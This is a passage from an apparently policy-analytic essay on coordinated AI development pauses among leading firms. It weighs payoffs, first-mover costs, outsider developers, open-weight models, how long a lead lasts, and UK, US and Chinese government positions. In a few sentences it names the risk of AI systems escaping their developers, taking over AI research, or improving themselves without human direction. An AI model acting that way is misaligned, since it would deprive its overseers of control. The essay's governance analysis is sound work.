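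On these numbers, each of the other firms still does 1.5 a month better by carrying on after one has stopped. The stop may still persuade them to follow, either by convincing them that the danger is real, since a competitor has given up money over it, or by leading their own staff, customers and governments to ask why they haven't stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, even a persuaded rival needs a reason to keep its word. The firm that goes first should therefore spend its three months offering the others a contract with a bond, instead of hoping that they copy it.

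Each firm would also rather that another went first. If OpenAI's stopping would bring about the joint pause, Anthropic gets its 60 without losing 4.5, and OpenAI can reason the same way about Anthropic. All five could therefore agree with the calculation and still wait for one another. The firm that would lose least by stopping is the natural one to go first, but its example may also influence the others least.

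The largest omission is the effect on a firm's position if nobody follows. The leading American developers are so close that losing three months could put the leader behind the others. Suppose a failed stop costs the firm a further 0.5 a month for two years, or 12 in total, in customers who never return. If a joint pause had no chance without the firm's stop, the stop would then need to succeed about 23% of the time to break even. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling investors to expect a $30 trillion market. A company with such hopes may fear losing its place far more than losing a quarter's sales.

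Restarting after a pause could be difficult too. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that investment drives AI's short-term progress, that investors scare easily, and that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people probably won't forget about something so valuable.

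Both are writing about AI development as a whole, and there Grace's argument seems stronger. The danger is greater for a single company that pauses, because investors who lose patience can stay in AI by moving their money to a rival that is still training. A lapse date would help here as well, because investors would know when the company expects to start again.

The sum also ignores timing. A firm has a limited lead, and if it uses up a month of it by stopping now, it won't have that month later, when research on more advanced systems might teach it more. But a firm that has never stopped doesn't know whether it can, so a short stop is useful practice whether or not anyone follows. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint", and treats it as one of three things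 that safe development depends on, along with progress in safety and the ability to judge risks.

Neither the calculation nor the table it comes from counts harm to people outside the five firms, which is a reason for a government or a foundation to cover part of the 4.5.

The direct effect of a stop depends on which activity the firm stops. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, the long first phase of training a model, pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait before using a new model in AI research throughout the period of fastest progress, he predicts that this would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60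 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends as a legal minimum, would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively.

These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest a trade-off for a company choosing how to go first. Delaying training looked like the bigger sacrifice, so it may do more to convince rivals, but it gained much less time than a rule about waiting periods. Other firms could also adopt the waiting rule with less sacrifice.

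No one knows how likely rivals are to follow. The record so far consists mainly of two cases. Evaluator access required little of developers, and OpenAI copied it within hours. No company was reported to have copied the training delay in its first week. On that evidence, a board that needed a 7.5-point increase could believe in it, but one that needed 30 points would find that hard.

### Developers who stay outside

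Even if all the leading American firms joined, other developers could stay out. Chinese developers answer to a different government. Publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may reject restraint altogether. New companies may enter the market after the leading firms have signed.

The damage an outsider does depends on the kind of danger. In the main version of the example, each firm that holds back removes a share of the risk, so four firms that hold back without the fifth still get 1.5 each. In the version where one release brings on the whole danger, the same four firms get −2.5 each, because they give up their business and prevent nothing. In that case, a contract that required only four signatures would hurt everyone who signed it.

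However, an outsider that is behind can't release a dangerous system until it has built one. Suppose the fifth developer needs nine months to catch up and the other four start holding back today. For those nine months, no one releases a dangerous system, and each of the four gets 2.5 a month. After that, the two versions have different outcomes.

| Length of the four firms' pause | Each firm's total if risk falls with every firm that holds back | Each firm's total if one release is enough |
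|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 12 months | 27 | 15 |
| 24 months | 45 | −15 |

If each firm's restraint helps regardless of what the others do, the four should keep holding back after the outsider releases its system, but if one release is enough to defeat the purpose, they should stop that day. In the second case, a partial agreement achieves only a delay, which is useful only if the firms use it to make their systems safer or to bring the outsider into the agreement. Plan C assumes the second case, so Alexander wants the firms to wait until the last possible moment.

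To time that moment correctly, the firms would have to know how far behind the outsider is. If they plan for nine months and the outsider needs only six, each ends up with 7.5, one third of what it expected. The outsider has no reason to correct their mistake. A contract can protect its signatories by ending the pause when an outsider releases a comparable system, instead of on a fixed date, but then somebody has to decide what counts as comparable.

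Open-weight models make this harder because their publishers can't withdraw them after release. An outsider that sells access to its model could join later and withdraw it, but an organiser would have to persuade an open-weight publisher to join before the release.

Some of these publishers would refuse on principle. Buterin sympathizes with open-weight labs in China and elsewhere. People who expect AI to be as important as the industrial revolution, but not to take over the world, can reasonably want everyone to share it and dislike a few companies in one country deciding who gets what. To them, a pause by the leading developers looks like an attempt to keep the technology for themselves. A refund bonus wouldn't change their minds, and in the single-release version, one such publisher is enough to limit everyone's pause.

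The pause itself encourages new firms to enter. If all five developers hold back, a sixth firm that releases a system gets a payoff of 5, twice what each of the five gets. Entry becomes more attractive the longer the pause lasts, and the paused companies' own researchers are best able to start such a firm. Few newcomers can pay for the computing power that a frontier model needs, which provides some protection. But that protection weakens as chips and methods improve, so a pause meant to last for years would need a law that applied to companies that don't exist yet.

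### How much time a lead buys

Amodei warns that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China. The same warning applies to any outsider that the signatories fear falling behind. His figures in StanislavKrym give rough limits for a full stop in training.

| Who stops training | Nearest developer outside | Longest stop before it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| The leading American firm | Another American firm | Rarely more than a few months |
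| All the leading American firms | A Chinese developer | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| All the leading American and Chinese firms | A developer further behind both | Longer, but nobody has given a figure |

Each row depends on persuading the closest rival outside the agreement to join, which may matter more than the number of signatures. A safety-minded firm two months ahead of a careless American rival can hold back for only two months before losing its lead, however many smaller companies sign with it. If that rival joins, the limit may rise to six months or more.

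The same figures undermine part of the calculation about going first, which assumes a 24-month joint pause. A pause that long needs China. If American firms expected to pause without China, they could count on at most 12 months, and a three-month stop would have to raise the chance of the joint pause by 15 percentage points instead of 7.5. If their lead were six months, the stop would have to raise that chance by 30 points.

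A developer loses less of its lead by holding back releases than by holding back training. It may not fall behind at all if it trains its next system while keeping its newest one off the market, and outsiders can't copy a model they can't use. But the most dangerous work then continues out of sight, so holding back only releases is a poor choice if the main concern is that AI systems will escape from their developers or take over AI research.

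Lifland concludes that an American pause alone is far from enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Amodei seems more hopeful that domestic measures could achieve most of what is needed. A pause among American firms would be very valuable if a year of frontier research could solve alignment, but if it would take a decade, the pause would be useful mainly for getting China to negotiate.

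### What the governments have said

The British government has gone furthest in asking for an agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham called for one and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

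None of those four subjects is a limit on speed, so the proposed compact would not be a mutual slowdown. Two of them, disclosure and independent checks, would still help make one possible, because they would let a country learn whether another was keeping its word. The G20 is a promising place to start, since both the United States and China belong to it, but it works by consensus, so any member can hold out for weaker language.

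The US government has shown little interest in slowing AI development. The White House's September pledge set no limit on the pace of development, and the administration mocked the companies' request for permission to coordinate a slowdown.

China's government has called for cooperation on AI more often than for restraint. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and then US president Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement limits one use of AI but not its development. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China's action plan of the same month called for risk assessments, but also for faster adoption of AI throughout the economy.

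A pause that began today would keep China 6 to 12 months behind the United States, and Chinese leaders could suspect that this was its purpose. American leaders would find a pause easier to accept now than after China had caught up. A three-month American pause that lapsed on a set date would be an offer as well as a signal, because it would let China close part of the gap before the two sides agreed on terms. It would also use up a quarter to a half of the American lead, which is the time American developers have for a pause if China refuses to join.
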